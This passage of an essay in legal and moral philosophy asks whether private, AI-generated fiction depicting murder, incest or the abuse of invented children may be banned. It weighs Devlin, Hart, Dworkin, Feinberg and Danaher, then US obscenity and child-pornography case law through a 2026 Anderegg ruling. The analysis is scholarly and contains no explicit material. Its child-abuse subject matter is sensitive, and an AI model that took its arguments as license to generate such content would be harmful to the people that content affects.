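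One defender of Devlin suggested that the burden of proof is lighter than Hart supposed, because a society may act on a sincere belief that it will disintegrate. The Victorian Web points out that this would also justify religious persecution, since persecutors have often sincerely held the same belief. People may act on a hunch in their own lives, but they need evidence before they make others suffer to avoid a speculative danger. That seems right, and the user who faces prison for a private story is a good example of someone made to suffer for such a danger.

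### Is disgust a moral position?

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection in *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals* (1966). According to *Objectivity in law and morality* (2014), he was attacking the idea that public opinion is a criterion of morality. Dworkin was willing to consider that a community might act on its moral convictions, but he denied that every strong feeling is one. He argued that someone who condemns homosexuality on moral grounds must be able to give a reason. "It makes me sick" doesn't qualify because it only reports a feeling, and a moral position is supposed to justify the feeling rather than the other way around. Prejudice against a group, a wildly implausible factual belief and an opinion copied from other people don't qualify either. The person must also be prepared to apply the principle behind the reason consistently.

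Critics who say that people should not enjoy stories about incest because incest is wrong must also condemn stories about murder, since murder is worse. They could reply that incest stories are meant to arouse readers, while murder stories are meant to horrify them. This distinction is at least relevant, but it would exempt an incest story written as a tragedy and condemn a murder story that someone found exciting.

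Critics of the invented-child story, by contrast, can say that nobody should take pleasure in the abuse of a child, even an imaginary one, and can apply the same principle to other stories that invite pleasure in cruelty. Their disgust then rests on a moral position, so it would pass Dworkin's test. Bassham thinks the test fails as a general answer to Devlin because it still permits laws against harmless conduct as long as they rest on genuine moral convictions.

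Devlin would probably have rejected the test. He had already said in his lecture that opponents of reform would be wrong if they were swayed by disgust alone, but he did not think they had to produce an argument. In his view, a society's moral judgments come from "the power of a common sense and not the power of reason". Many people would struggle to explain why incest between willing adults is wrong, and they might still be right. But it seems reasonable to ask them for a reason when they want to imprison someone for writing about it.

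### Protecting a way of life

Hart and Dworkin found a second argument in Devlin's work, and Hart called it the *conservative thesis*. On this view, the majority may protect its moral environment from change because it values that environment, even if society would survive the change. Bassham finds little of this argument in Devlin's writing, but the philosopher Basil Mitchell defended a version of it in *Law, Morality, and Religion in a Secular Society* (1967). Mitchell thought the law may protect a society's essential institutions and the morality associated with them. He counted marriage among these institutions, and he also wanted to preserve characteristic features of Welsh life, such as the language and the traditional Sunday.

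The Victorian Web objects that apartheid was characteristic of South Africa. It also argues that Mitchell conflated protecting a way of life from outsiders with forcing it on a society's own members. The Welsh may have a right to protect their way of life from the English, but it does not follow that they may force it on other Welsh people who want to live differently. A ban on private fiction would likewise restrict a society's own members.

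The conservative thesis needs less evidence than the disintegration thesis, but it still needs some. On Bassham's reading, its defenders must show that the immoral conduct threatens to erode a valuable institution and that the benefit of saving it outweighs the law's drawbacks. For the incest story, that institution would presumably be the family, and they would have to explain how a text that no relative ever sees could weaken it. Bassham also endorses a reply by Feinberg and the philosopher Andrew Altman, who hold that individual rights can require a society to accept some risks to its way of life. For instance, a government may not restrict someone's religion just because its practice might subtly change the moral climate.

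Most early critics sided with Hart, but Devlin has gained support since. In *Moral reasons and the limitation of liberty* (1999), Murphy wrote that he was alarmed by his own growing sympathy for Devlin's attack on Mill. According to *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, well over half of the contributors to a 2013 special journal issue on the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book thought that Devlin had the better argument. Lacey (2023) also describes a recent revival of legal moralism in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*. But this revival does not supply the evidence that Hart asked for, because a person can be a legal moralist without believing that immorality makes societies collapse.

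### How could unseen stories affect society?

Devlin's ground for restriction applies even when no one else sees the fiction, but his disintegration thesis still predicts an effect on society, so there must be some way for private fiction to affect people other than the user. Bassham finds three possible ways in Devlin's writings: a vice may make the person who indulges in it less useful to society, it may become widespread, or it may weaken other people's attachment to the shared morality.

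The Victorian Web says that any physical damage done by drink and drugs has nothing to do with whether they violate the shared morality, so it can't support the disintegration thesis. The same applies if a user stays up every night with the murder story and is too tired to work.

The number of people who do something in private does not by itself justify punishing it. Widespread drunkenness would be a disaster because each drunkard does some damage, perhaps by missing work or neglecting his children, and the damage adds up. Ten million private stories have no effect on other people if each one has none. If each carries a tiny risk of violence, the argument is again about harm to particular people.

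The third route is more promising, because the stories might change what users themselves believe, and users are members of society too, even if nobody else knows what they read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of adults think incest is wrong. A quarter of all adults, all of whom share this view at first, read incest stories, and one in fifty of these readers changes their mind. The share who think incest is wrong then falls to 94.5%. A larger effect is possible, but Devlin himself thought that most people who break the shared morality know they are doing wrong. If that is true of these readers, they still hold the belief that the stories are supposed to destroy. The murder story depends on the reader believing that murder is wrong, since otherwise an unrepentant killer would not be chilling.

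Widespread use could also affect people who never read the stories. The public might learn from newspapers and surveys that millions of people write them, even without knowing who those people are or what they wrote. Hart accepted that if the law tolerates departures from conventional sexual morality and the public learns of them, that morality may become more permissive. He saw no sign of this in European countries that did not punish homosexuality. Devlin worried that some citizens would take the law's permission as approval.

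So general knowledge that people write such fiction can affect attitudes, but it is not clear how far. Someone who hears that a fifth of adults write incest stories may conclude that writing them is normal without thinking any better of incest itself. Everyone knows that crime novels are popular, yet people rarely seem to think better of murder as a result. The invented-child story is more worrying, because a man who already wants to excuse child abuse might take comfort from learning that many others enjoy reading about it.

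Parents might also trust coaches and babysitters less if they learned that one adult in fifty had written the invented-child story, since they could not tell who had. This loss of trust would harm society, but it is nearly the opposite of what the disintegration thesis predicts. The parents would be suspicious precisely because they still agree that child abuse is terrible. A ban would not clearly restore their trust, since people could go on writing in secret.

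On Durkheim's theory, the social effect comes from the punishment rather than the story. Prosecuting one user might unite the public in condemning him and so strengthen its shared beliefs. But it would do this just as well if his story affected no one, and the trials of people who abuse real children already give the public plenty of opportunity to condemn abuse.

Researchers could test some of this by following users and similar non-users for several years and regularly asking both groups about incest, child abuse and violence, as well as theft and broken promises. If morality is a seamless web, users should become more tolerant of dishonesty too. To study the effect of general knowledge, researchers could tell a random half of a group of non-users how common such stories are and see whether this changes their views of the acts themselves or only of the stories.

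## Can it be wrong to imagine evil for pleasure, and would that justify a ban?

A moralist can give up the disintegration thesis and say that it is wrong to enjoy the invented-child story, whether or not this damages society. That is close to what Hart called the extreme thesis. The moralist no longer has to show an effect on other people, but must show that the user does something wrong when he reads alone, and that this wrong is the law's business. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. It is usually wrong to lie to a friend about why you missed her birthday party, but nobody thinks the law should punish it.

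### Depicting, endorsing, enjoying and desiring

People who call a story evil may be objecting to what it *depicts*, what it *endorses*, what a reader *enjoys* in it, or what a reader *desires*. A war novel that depicts massacres endorses them only if it presents them as good or acceptable. A reader enjoys the massacre itself, rather than the prose or the suspense, if the victims' suffering is part of what pleases him. He desires it if he wants a massacre to happen in real life.

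The narrator, author and reader of a story often have different attitudes toward the evil in it. In Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, an eloquent man excuses his abuse of a girl. In *Does Obscenity Cause Moral Harm?*, Koppelman (2005) notes that critics have argued for half a century about whether Nabokov let this narrator dominate the novel too much, and that some readers miss how the author undermines him. Nabokov does not endorse the abuse his narrator defends, and a reader can enjoy the narrator's wit without enjoying what he does to the girl.

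Even when a text does endorse an evil, readers may not accept it in imagination. Shim and Liao's *Ethics and Imagination* discusses a sentence that the philosopher Kendall Walton invented, in which a mother does the right thing by killing her baby because it is a girl. People who can easily imagine talking donkeys struggle to imagine that this killing was right. Some philosophers think we are unable to imagine it, and others think we are unwilling. Either way, if an AI system wrote that the abuse in the invented-child story was harmless, the user might not accept this even while reading.

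It is also unclear whose endorsement would count. According to *On the Ethics of Imagination and Ethical-Aesthetic Value Interaction in Fiction*, works of fiction have ethical value only through the attitudes of actual agents. If so, and if the AI system has no attitudes, the moralist should look mainly at the attitudes of the user who requested and reads the story.

### Does it matter that the evil is fictional?

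Smuts is one of several philosophers who think it is wrong in itself to take pleasure in evil, even when the evil is imaginary. His paper *The Ethics of Singing Along* begins with a 1990 album by the rap group Geto Boys, which includes songs about rape and murder. Someone who sings along speaks the killer's lines, which is rather like asking for the murder story and enjoying its narrator. Shim and Liao give the example of someone who enjoys imagining the torture of children but never hurts one. Many people would feel something is wrong with this, even if they were certain no child was in danger.

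The philosopher Berys Gaut adds that our responses to imagined people can reveal our attitudes to real ones. A man who fantasizes about raping an invented woman still imagines her as a *woman*, so his fantasy can reveal his attitude to real women. This seems a fair worry about some fantasies, but the victim's belonging to a real group can't be enough by itself to show a bad attitude toward that group. Readers of detective novels imagine the victims as human beings, yet those who look forward to the second murder don't usually hold human life in low regard.

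Brandon Cooke makes the main opposing argument. He distinguishes imagining something from *fictively* imagining it, that is, imagining it as part of a fiction. Even if it is sometimes wrong to enjoy imagining an act, he argues, "nothing follows about the ethical status of fictively imagining" the same act. He makes an exception for fiction used to encourage a blameworthy belief or attitude about the real world. A racist novel intended to make readers despise their actual neighbors would be an example.

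Gert Gooskens defends a similar separation for video games. He argues that a player who attacks a game character intends to do so only "as if" it were real, so we can't call the act right or wrong. Danaher (2017), in an article on sex robots, *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, replies that a person who cries at a painting of a starving child is really crying. The user's pleasure in the invented-child story is likewise real. But that pleasure doesn't show that the user wants a child to suffer, just as the viewer's tears don't show that he believes a child is starving in front of him.

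In *'It's Just a Story'*, their reply to Cooke, Bartel and Cremaldi (2017) argue that fictive imagining can be blameworthy when a person uses it to serve an immoral desire. Their example is pornography about rape, which they think works properly only if it engages the consumer's desires. A plainer version of the argument, in an OUPblog article, is that a fleeting thought of kicking your boss in the shins is no cause for concern, but a fantasy that someone returns to and refines probably reflects a desire, and satisfying that desire in imagination may strengthen it.

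This position is easier to defend than a general rule against enjoying fictional evil, because it doesn't condemn ordinary thriller readers. But it depends on identifying the desire correctly. Christopher Cherry distinguishes "surrogate" fantasies, about things the person would like to happen, from "autonomous" fantasies, about things the person does not want to happen at all. Todd (2012) argues in *Imagination, Fantasy, and Sexual Desire* that people who engage with pornography as fiction have desire-like imaginings rather than real desires. If he is right, even strong arousal may not show that the reader wants the real thing.

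A case that Koppelman takes from the psychotherapist Michael Bader supports Cherry's distinction. A feminist patient he calls Jan could reach orgasm with her husband only by imagining that a large stranger was forcing sex on her, although she loathed such men in real life. Bader concluded that she saw men as fragile and feared that her sexuality would overwhelm them, and that imagining a man too strong to be hurt relieved her guilt. Bader's interpretation may be wrong, but Jan clearly didn't want a stranger to attack her.

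Another difficulty is that people don't choose their desires. OUPblog holds that merely having a desire for murder or child abuse is wrong. Several readers disagreed in the comments, and one suggested that the wrong lies in encouraging the desire, for instance by dwelling on it. That seems a better target for blame, because asking for another story is a choice. But another reader pointed out that a fantasy might relieve a desire instead of strengthening it, and that we would need to know which it does. So this moral judgment partly depends on the same uncertain psychology as the argument about harm.

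George Sher goes further than Cooke and thinks morality does not govern private thought at all. One of his reasons is that prohibitions on thoughts have no clear boundaries. This reason is weaker for private fiction, because a written request is easier to identify than a passing thought. His other reason is that nobody else can enter a person's subjective world. That applies to the pleasure of reading a story but only partly to the text, which someone else could read.

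### The gamer's dilemma

Many people who don't mind shooting characters in a video game would be appalled by a game in which the player sexually abused a child. The philosopher Morgan Luck asked in 2009 what could justify the difference, since neither game has a real victim. If nothing does, then both acts are permissible or neither is. This problem, called the *gamer's dilemma*, is a good test for anyone who wants to ban stories about sexually abusing invented children but allow stories about murder.

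Luck thought the usual explanations applied equally well to both acts. Either game might affect how players behave. A player might enjoy either one because he is attracted to the real crime or for another reason, such as a taste for breaking taboos. He might also have to commit the act to reach some other goal in the game.

Some philosophers accept the dilemma and treat both acts alike. Others have looked for a difference between them, mainly in motive, sexual inequality and social meaning.

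The simplest proposal is to judge players by their motives. A player usually kills in order to win, and a game of chess could give him much the same satisfaction. It is harder to think of an innocent reason to seek out a game whose whole point is child abuse. Some players do kill for the pleasure of killing, as Luck would point out, but this supports the proposal, because most people would also be disturbed by a player who ignored the objective and kept replaying one character's terrified death. The judgment then depends on what the player enjoys, and only loosely on which crime the game depicts.

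A second proposal comes from Neil Levy's work on child pornography, which argued that even computer-generated material is objectionable because it makes sexual inequality erotic. Christopher Bartel later used this idea to answer Luck. It explains why sexual content might matter more than depictions of killing. However, it is partly a claim about how such material affects relations between men and women, and a text with one reader can affect those relations only through its effect on that reader.

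Stephanie Patridge proposes that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning", which a person cannot reasonably ignore. Danaher illustrates this with a game that depicts black people as apes. A player who laughs at the picture and sees nothing racist in it is insensitive to something he ought to notice, even if he has no wish to mistreat anyone. Patridge thinks games that reward players for rape are similar, because men have long used sexual violence to keep women subordinate. Games about murder usually have no such meaning, though a game about lynching would.

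This explains why a player might deserve criticism without having any criminal desire, though it is less clear that he always does. Patridge allows that a black artist might use racist images to draw attention to racism, and survivors of abuse might write about it to understand what happened to them. To judge the reader of a private story, we would have to know who he was and how he was using the text.

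### Which of the four stories is wrong?

The *murder story* is usually innocent on all these views, since few readers enjoy the victim's pain or want anyone killed. Smuts would criticize a reader who did relish the pain, but that reader might be reading the same words as everyone else, so banning the text would be a poor way to target him.

Smuts's principle applies to the *incest story* only if consensual incest between adults is bad in itself. Bartel and Cremaldi's argument likewise requires an immoral desire. A moralist therefore has to settle whether the act is wrong before criticizing anyone for imagining it. This is harder than with murder or child abuse because the story has no victim.

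The moralist has the strongest case against the *invented-child story*, at least when the user asks for it because the abuse arouses him. He then enjoys the evil itself and may also desire it. I think he does wrong if he deliberately cultivates that desire, even if he never acts on it. The case is much weaker if the abuse is only part of the plot, as in a story about a detective who catches an abuser, or about an adult who finally tells her sister what happened to her.

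The *neighbor story* loses much of the protection that Cooke's argument gives the other stories, because the victim is a real person. The plot is still invented, but it is easier to suspect that a man who writes such scenes using his neighbor's real name has feelings about the actual neighbor. Shim and Liao also report a debate on whether a belief, such as one based on a racial stereotype, can wrong someone even if the believer never expresses it or acts on it. They suggest asking the same about imagination. If a private thought can wrong the person it is about, the neighbor has been wronged without knowing it. But someone who believes something about the neighbor takes it to be true, whereas the user knows the story is false.

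### When is a wrong the law's business?

Feinberg could agree with the moralist that the user does wrong by enjoying the invented-child story and still oppose a ban. In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, he distinguished evils that give somebody a grievance, such as burglary, from evils that do not, such as an evil thought that never leads to anything. He called evils of the second kind "free-floating" when they also have no connection with anyone's welfare.

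Feinberg did not deny that free-floating evils are evils, but he objected to using force against a person to prevent them. Jailing the user for his story would take months of his life and give him a serious grievance, while leaving him alone would give nobody a grievance. Feinberg found some cases harder, especially Irving Kristol's example of willing gladiators who fight to the death before a stadium full of people. By the end of the book, he allowed that a free-floating evil might carry a little weight in principle, though hardly ever enough to justify a criminal law. The invented-child story is a much easier case for him than the gladiators, because nobody dies and there is no crowd.

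Michael Moore, by contrast, is a retributivist: he thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment and that giving it to them is good in itself. In *Placing Blame* (1997), he concludes that the law has a reason to punish any culpable wrong, whether or not it harmed anybody. That would include the user's wrong, if he has committed one. But Moore also gives weight to liberty, to the drawbacks of enforcement and to the chance that legislators are mistaken about morality. These considerations weigh heavily against a ban here, because the wrong is probably slight, enforcement means reading people's private writing, and philosophers disagree about whether the user did anything wrong.

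Antony Duff thinks Moore's view covers too much conduct. Danaher reports that Duff distinguishes *ambitious* legal moralism, which makes any immoral conduct a candidate for punishment, from his own *modest* version, which covers only "public wrongs". A public wrong is immoral conduct that calls for a collective response and deserves public condemnation. For Duff, it can still happen in private. Domestic violence takes place at home, but it is a public wrong because the whole community should stand up for the victim.

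Duff has suggested that extreme pornography and hate speech can be public wrongs even without harmful consequences. A supporter of a ban could say the same of the invented-child story. But domestic violence has a victim whom the community can stand up for. With the story, the community would have to act on behalf of real children in general, and would need to explain how a text that none of them will ever see wrongs them.

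Perfectionists instead think the state should help people live good lives. Robert P. George doubts that force alone can make people virtuous, but he thinks the law can protect the moral surroundings in which they form their characters. He objects to pornography because, in words Koppelman quotes, it arouses desire "utterly unintegrated with the procreative and unitive goods" of marriage. Koppelman replies that such desire is not clearly always wrong, and that even the marriages George most admires probably contain some. George's concern with surroundings also applies more to public displays than to private chats, so it might more easily support a rule against advertising such stories, or perhaps against selling them, than a rule against writing one for yourself.

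Steven Wall argues, in Danaher's summary, that good moral habits are essential to self-respect, and self-respect to living well. So if the law may protect people's well-being, it may also protect their characters. Wall replies to the liberal objection about autonomy that a law can make an option harder to pursue without closing it off, and that removing a temptation can give some people more control over their lives.

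Even if it is wrong to imagine evil for pleasure, a ban is justified on that ground only if it improves people's character or at least stops it from getting worse. A man who gives up murder stories only because he fears arrest may be no kinder than before. A conviction for writing about child abuse would probably damage a writer's self-respect far more than the story did.

### Danaher's argument about robots

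Danaher gives the most detailed account of how a moralist could justify punishing a sexual act that has no victim. He considers robots that look and behave like children or like adults who refuse consent. He assumes that the robots have no moral status and that using them makes nobody more or less likely to attack a real person. He argues that the criminal law may in principle deal with some wrongs that don't harm others, and that using such a robot is a wrong of this kind. He defends the first premise only by saying that it follows from either Wall's theory or Duff's.

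His easiest case is a man who mistakes the robot for a real child. English law can punish an attempt to commit a crime even when success is impossible. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who believed he was carrying illegal drugs, although the substance was harmless vegetable matter. Someone who thinks he is abusing a real child has likewise tried to commit a terrible crime, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a user who knows he is reading a story.

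Danaher relies on Patridge to argue that a user who knows the robot is a machine either wants to commit the real act or is insensitive to what the imitation means. He thinks the evidence about the user's character is stronger than in a video game because the user acts with his own body instead of through an avatar on a screen. He also cites an experiment in which people found it hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table or hit someone's knee with a fake hammer, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. He infers that anyone who enjoys abusing a childlike robot either lacks this aversion or has worked to overcome it.

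By the same reasoning, text provides weaker evidence than a game, since the user hits nothing and may not even picture himself in the scene. But Danaher notes that only the author creates the objectionable scene in a novel, while a game player helps create it each time he plays. Someone who asks an AI system for the invented-child story and then directs the plot is closer to the player than to someone who buys a finished book.

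Danaher says that the acts are "harmful to moral character", as Wall's theory requires, but most of his evidence concerns what they reveal about character. If the user was already cruel, his request for the story may be good evidence of his cruelty without making him any worse. Punishing him would then amount to punishing him for the kind of person he is. To show harm, Danaher would need evidence that using the robot or reading the story makes people crueler than they would otherwise be.

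Danaher's use of Duff's theory has a different problem. He thinks ignoring a social meaning is a public wrong because it shows a failure to relate properly to other members of society. That would also seem to cover a man who laughs at a racist cartoon alone. We may think badly of him, but few people would want to prosecute him, and Danaher's premises do not explain why a robot or a story is different.

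Danaher presents his case as tentative and has considerable sympathy for the liberal view. He accepts that the case for a ban would fail if robots significantly reduced real abuse, since real abuse is so much worse. But if the evidence is unclear, he thinks this may slightly favor a ban on robots that simulate rape. He borrows the legal philosopher Leslie Green's idea that law can improve a society's attitudes to consent, and argues that we should avoid making those attitudes worse. This argument is about effects on real women, so a liberal could accept it if the risk were large enough. It would need considerable adjustment to apply to a text that nobody else reads.

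Rivers (2026), in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, also defends a ban on what she calls "robotic sexual violence", but tries to avoid relying on a particular view of virtue. She argues that sex robots may worsen existing injustices in who is believed, and so weaken the enforcement of women's and girls' rights. Her argument concerns real people who may not get justice, and it would be stronger against a widely sold robot than against one man's story.

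Danaher admits that catching users might require a serious invasion of privacy, but he suggests that internet-connected robots could make monitoring practical and that people may now care less about privacy than they used to. I doubt this helps much. People put up with many things they haven't agreed to, and most would be especially unwilling to share a record of their sexual fantasies. His alternative of targeting manufacturers and suppliers avoids much of the problem for robots, but a supplier of hosted fiction has to inspect the user's words to know what it is supplying.

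### Protecting the reader's character

Feinberg doubts that becoming a worse person harms someone who had no interest in being good, which is a problem for moral paternalism. Koppelman cites the political theorist Harry Clor, who replies that if Feinberg were right, a parent who taught a child to be kind and said "it's for your own good" would be telling a falsehood or a myth. Koppelman admits that this does not refute Feinberg but thinks it shows how far Feinberg's view is from what parents believe.

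He also borrows a story from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A woman thinks her daughter-in-law is vulgar, but always treats her well. After the younger woman has moved abroad or died, the mother-in-law thinks again and comes to see her as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. She doesn't treat anyone differently, yet she seems to have done something good. If a private change of mind can make a person better, another could presumably make her worse.

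Koppelman uses two terms from the critic Wayne Booth to explain how fiction might cause moral harm. *Nonce beliefs* are those a reader accepts only for the length of the story, such as that a goose lays golden eggs. *Fixed norms* are those the story relies on that also apply outside it, such as that greed is foolish. Moral harm occurs when a reader takes in a bad fixed norm without questioning it. For pornography, he has in mind the norm that other people are mere sexual objects whose feelings don't matter.

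Koppelman applies this test to a website of fantasies about cooking and eating women, whose creator says that real violence makes him angry and insists on keeping fantasy separate from reality. He compares it with a *Playboy* magazine called *Exotic Beauties*, which contains only posed nudes, none of them white. He thinks the website has much better fixed norms, but a censor who looked only at the subject matter would almost certainly ban the website rather than the magazine.

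Koppelman accepts that some pornography causes moral harm, but he gives four reasons not to use the criminal law against it. His test for bad fixed norms is too vague to tell people in advance what is forbidden. It would also reach far beyond pornography, because plenty of popular fiction teaches bad lessons about violence or money. Banning a text might prevent no harm, since the harm depends on who reads it and how. Finally, Americans disagree deeply about what moral harm is, especially about sex, so he thinks the state should not choose people's fantasies, just as it should not choose their religion.

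All four reasons apply to private fiction, and the third is even stronger there. With a published book, the censor can guess how a typical reader will respond. The invented-child story has one reader, and its effect depends on whether he is a man cultivating a desire, a novelist or a survivor. Koppelman thinks some men with aggressive tendencies are "morally fragile" in the way children are, but says the law can't limit their reading without controlling everyone's. That is less true of an AI service, which can treat users differently, though it would need a reliable way to tell which kind of reader each user is.

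*Ordinary paternalism* is easier to justify because it need not treat the story as wicked. Suppose a user stays up until four every morning with the murder story, has lost his job and has tried several times to stop. He needs help, as he would if he were addicted to crossword puzzles. A therapist could help him, or he could ask the provider to lock him out at night. Someone whom the stories leave frightened or depressed also needs help, whether or not the stories are wicked. Danaher, discussing Wall, notes that a compulsion may prevent people from acting on their considered preferences, so a restriction can sometimes increase their freedom.

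Comparing murder stories with crosswords helps test a paternalist's motives. Someone who would stop an addict from losing sleep over murder stories, but not over crosswords, must be worried about more than lost sleep. The stories may give the addict nightmares, which would be a genuine difference. If the only difference is that the stories are vile, the concern is about the addict's character. Most users are not compulsive or distressed, so ordinary paternalism can't justify a general ban.

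### Fictional child abuse material

The legal scholar Hadeel Al-Alosi has tested the main principles against laws on sexual material about invented children. She concludes that the offense principle and legal moralism, including moral paternalism, are stronger grounds for a ban than the harm principle. She extends this conclusion to "simple possession", which means keeping the material without passing it on, but acknowledges that these grounds have their own problems.

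Her ranking is plausible for material that people sell or post online. Others may come across it, and many would be deeply offended. Those who distribute it also promote the idea that children are suitable objects of sexual interest. The evidence that it leads to the abuse of real children is much less certain.

When nobody else sees the invented-child story, it offends nobody directly, and distress at the mere thought of it depends on the belief that it is wrong. The two stronger grounds, harm and offense, then no longer jointly support a ban, and the case for one rests almost entirely on moralism and moral paternalism. The moralist can plausibly say that some users do wrong by enjoying the story, but still has to explain why the state should punish a wrong that gives nobody a grievance. The moral paternalist has to show that prosecution would make those users better people.

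A possession law would apply to everyone who keeps such a text. A man who wants to abuse children and a woman writing about her own childhood could have nearly identical files, so to punish only the man, a court would have to establish what he felt as he read.

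## How have courts treated fiction kept private?

American courts give the strongest protection to people who simply possess obscene material at home. They base this protection on privacy and freedom of thought, so it doesn't depend on proof that the material is harmless. But the protection covers little beyond possession, and a person who requests a story from an AI system may also be making or receiving it. Courts in other countries have set different limits.

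### The right to read at home

Police searching Robert Stanley's house in Georgia for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film, and the state convicted him of possessing obscene matter. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It accepted that states have broad power to regulate obscenity, but held that they may not use it to punish a person merely for having obscene material "in the privacy of his own home".

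Georgia claimed a right to protect "the individual's mind from the effects of obscenity", which is nearly pure moral paternalism. The Court rejected this in principle, because a government may not control what people privately think. Georgia also argued that obscenity might lead to sexual violence, but the Court found little evidence for that. Finally, Georgia argued that a ban on possession would help enforce the ban on distribution, because distribution is hard to prove. The Court did not think this justified intruding on a person's freedom to read.

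In three 1973 cases, the Court declined to extend its protection of obscene material beyond possession at home. In *United States v. 12 200-Foot Reels*, it held that a person has no right to import obscene films even for private use. In *United States v. Orito*, it let Congress ban the carriage of obscene material between states. In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, it let Georgia act against a cinema that showed obscene films only to willing adults. The Court accepted in *Paris* that the public has an interest in the moral quality of community life, and said lawmakers could assume a link between obscenity and crime without conclusive proof. It had earlier rejected similar arguments for punishing a man who kept obscene films at home.

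### Real children and invented ones

*New York v. Ferber* (1982) made sexual images of real children a separate category that states may ban whether or not the images are obscene. The defendant had sold two such films to an undercover officer. The Court based its decision on harm to children. Making the films involves abusing them, circulating the films prolongs the injury, and sales give abusers a reason to make more.

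In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also found that the harm to real children outweighed the privacy of the home, and it upheld Ohio's ban on possessing child pornography. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Clyde Osborne's house, and he invoked *Stanley*. The Court said that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploits children, whereas Georgia had been trying to regulate Stanley's mind. It added that the photographs permanently record the abuse and that abusers use such pictures to seduce other children. It still ordered a new trial because of a fault in the jury instructions.

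In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that only appear to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the law before any of its members had been prosecuted. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on these images because making them does not involve abusing a child. The law also covered images that were not obscene, and could have applied to serious films about teenage sexuality.

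The Court did not rule on a separate ban on "morphed" images, which alter innocent pictures of real children to make them look sexual. Nobody had challenged that ban, but the Court noted that such images affect the interests of real children. Like a morphed image, the neighbor story uses a real person, but the neighbor is an adult and a text does not show his face.

### What *Anderegg* decided

Congress responded in 2003 with a statute on *obscene* images of minors, including drawings and cartoons. The statute expressly does not require the minor to exist. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. Lee (2026) describes the allegations in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, writing for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The government alleges that Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, on his laptop, made hundreds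 of realistic sexual images of young children, sent some to a minor on Instagram and explained how he had made them. The government concedes that the images in the case do not show any actual child.

The government charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing such images, and with transferring obscene material to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed that dismissal on August 25, 2026. The government had first argued that *Stanley* was different because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscenity about adults, but the court held that the decision depended on the films being in the home, not on what they showed.

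The court still had to decide whether virtual images endanger real children enough to justify an exception like the one in *Osborne*. The government gave four reasons, and the court found that the Supreme Court had already rejected all of them in *Free Speech Coalition*.

The first reason was that offenders could use the images to groom children. The Supreme Court had answered that the government can't ban material fit for adults just because a child might see it. The second reason was that the images could normalize abuse for the person who looks at them. The Court had found only a remote connection between speech that may encourage certain thoughts and any later abuse.

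The government's third argument was that banning virtual images would shrink the market for images of real abuse. The Supreme Court had found this implausible, since few pornographers would risk prison by abusing children if invented images sold equally well. The fourth argument was that if nobody can tell real images from virtual ones, defendants can claim that their pictures are artificial, and police may waste time searching for children who do not exist. The Court had held that a government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

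Of the four reasons, only normalization clearly applies to the invented-child story, because nobody would mistake a text for a photograph of real abuse and a private text never reaches a child. The evidence for normalization is disputed.

*Free Speech Coalition* left room for better evidence to change the result in a later case. The Supreme Court said the government would need to show "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. According to the judgment reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government instead repeated its arguments from 2002. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They quoted a 2012 report by the United States Sentencing Commission, which said most research suggests that viewing images of child abuse does not, "in the absence of other risk factors", cause people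 to commit sex offenses.

Two of the three judges, Lee and Kolar, also asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a separate opinion written by Lee. It noted that Justices O'Connor and Thomas had warned in 2002 that realistic artificial images might one day make the laws against real ones unenforceable. Some experts think that day has come. Lee also raised a problem that the government had not. Researchers found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers want such images for training, demand for virtual images could increase demand for real ones, which would undermine the Supreme Court's answer about the market. The record in *Anderegg* contained too little evidence for the judges to settle this.

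The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it holds the statute unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg's possession at home. In November, Calvert (2026) argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the decision shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law on obscenity and virtual images.

### Can words alone be obscene?

The 2003 statute covers only images, but American courts have long held that words can be obscene too. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Kaplan v. California* (1973), a case about a book without pictures. Under the test from *Miller v. California*, decided the same year, a work is obscene if it meets three conditions. An average person applying community standards would have to find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex. The work must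 also depict, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct defined by law. Finally, it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value as a whole.

This test does not require evidence that anyone will be hurt. Its first two conditions look much like Devlin's jury box, because twelve people decide whether their community would condemn the work. The third condition protects serious writing even if the community would condemn it.

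The obscenity test does not cover a murder story that contains no sex. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to extend obscenity to violence. It also found that California's research did not show that such games cause minors to act aggressively.

Dwight Whorley used a public computer at a Virginia state employment office to receive obscene cartoons of children. He also sent and received emails that described the sexual abuse of children in words alone. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld his convictions, including those over the emails. It distinguished *Stanley* by focusing on the movement of obscene material through channels of commerce rather than its possession. Privacy would also have been hard for Whorley to argue, since he was not at home.

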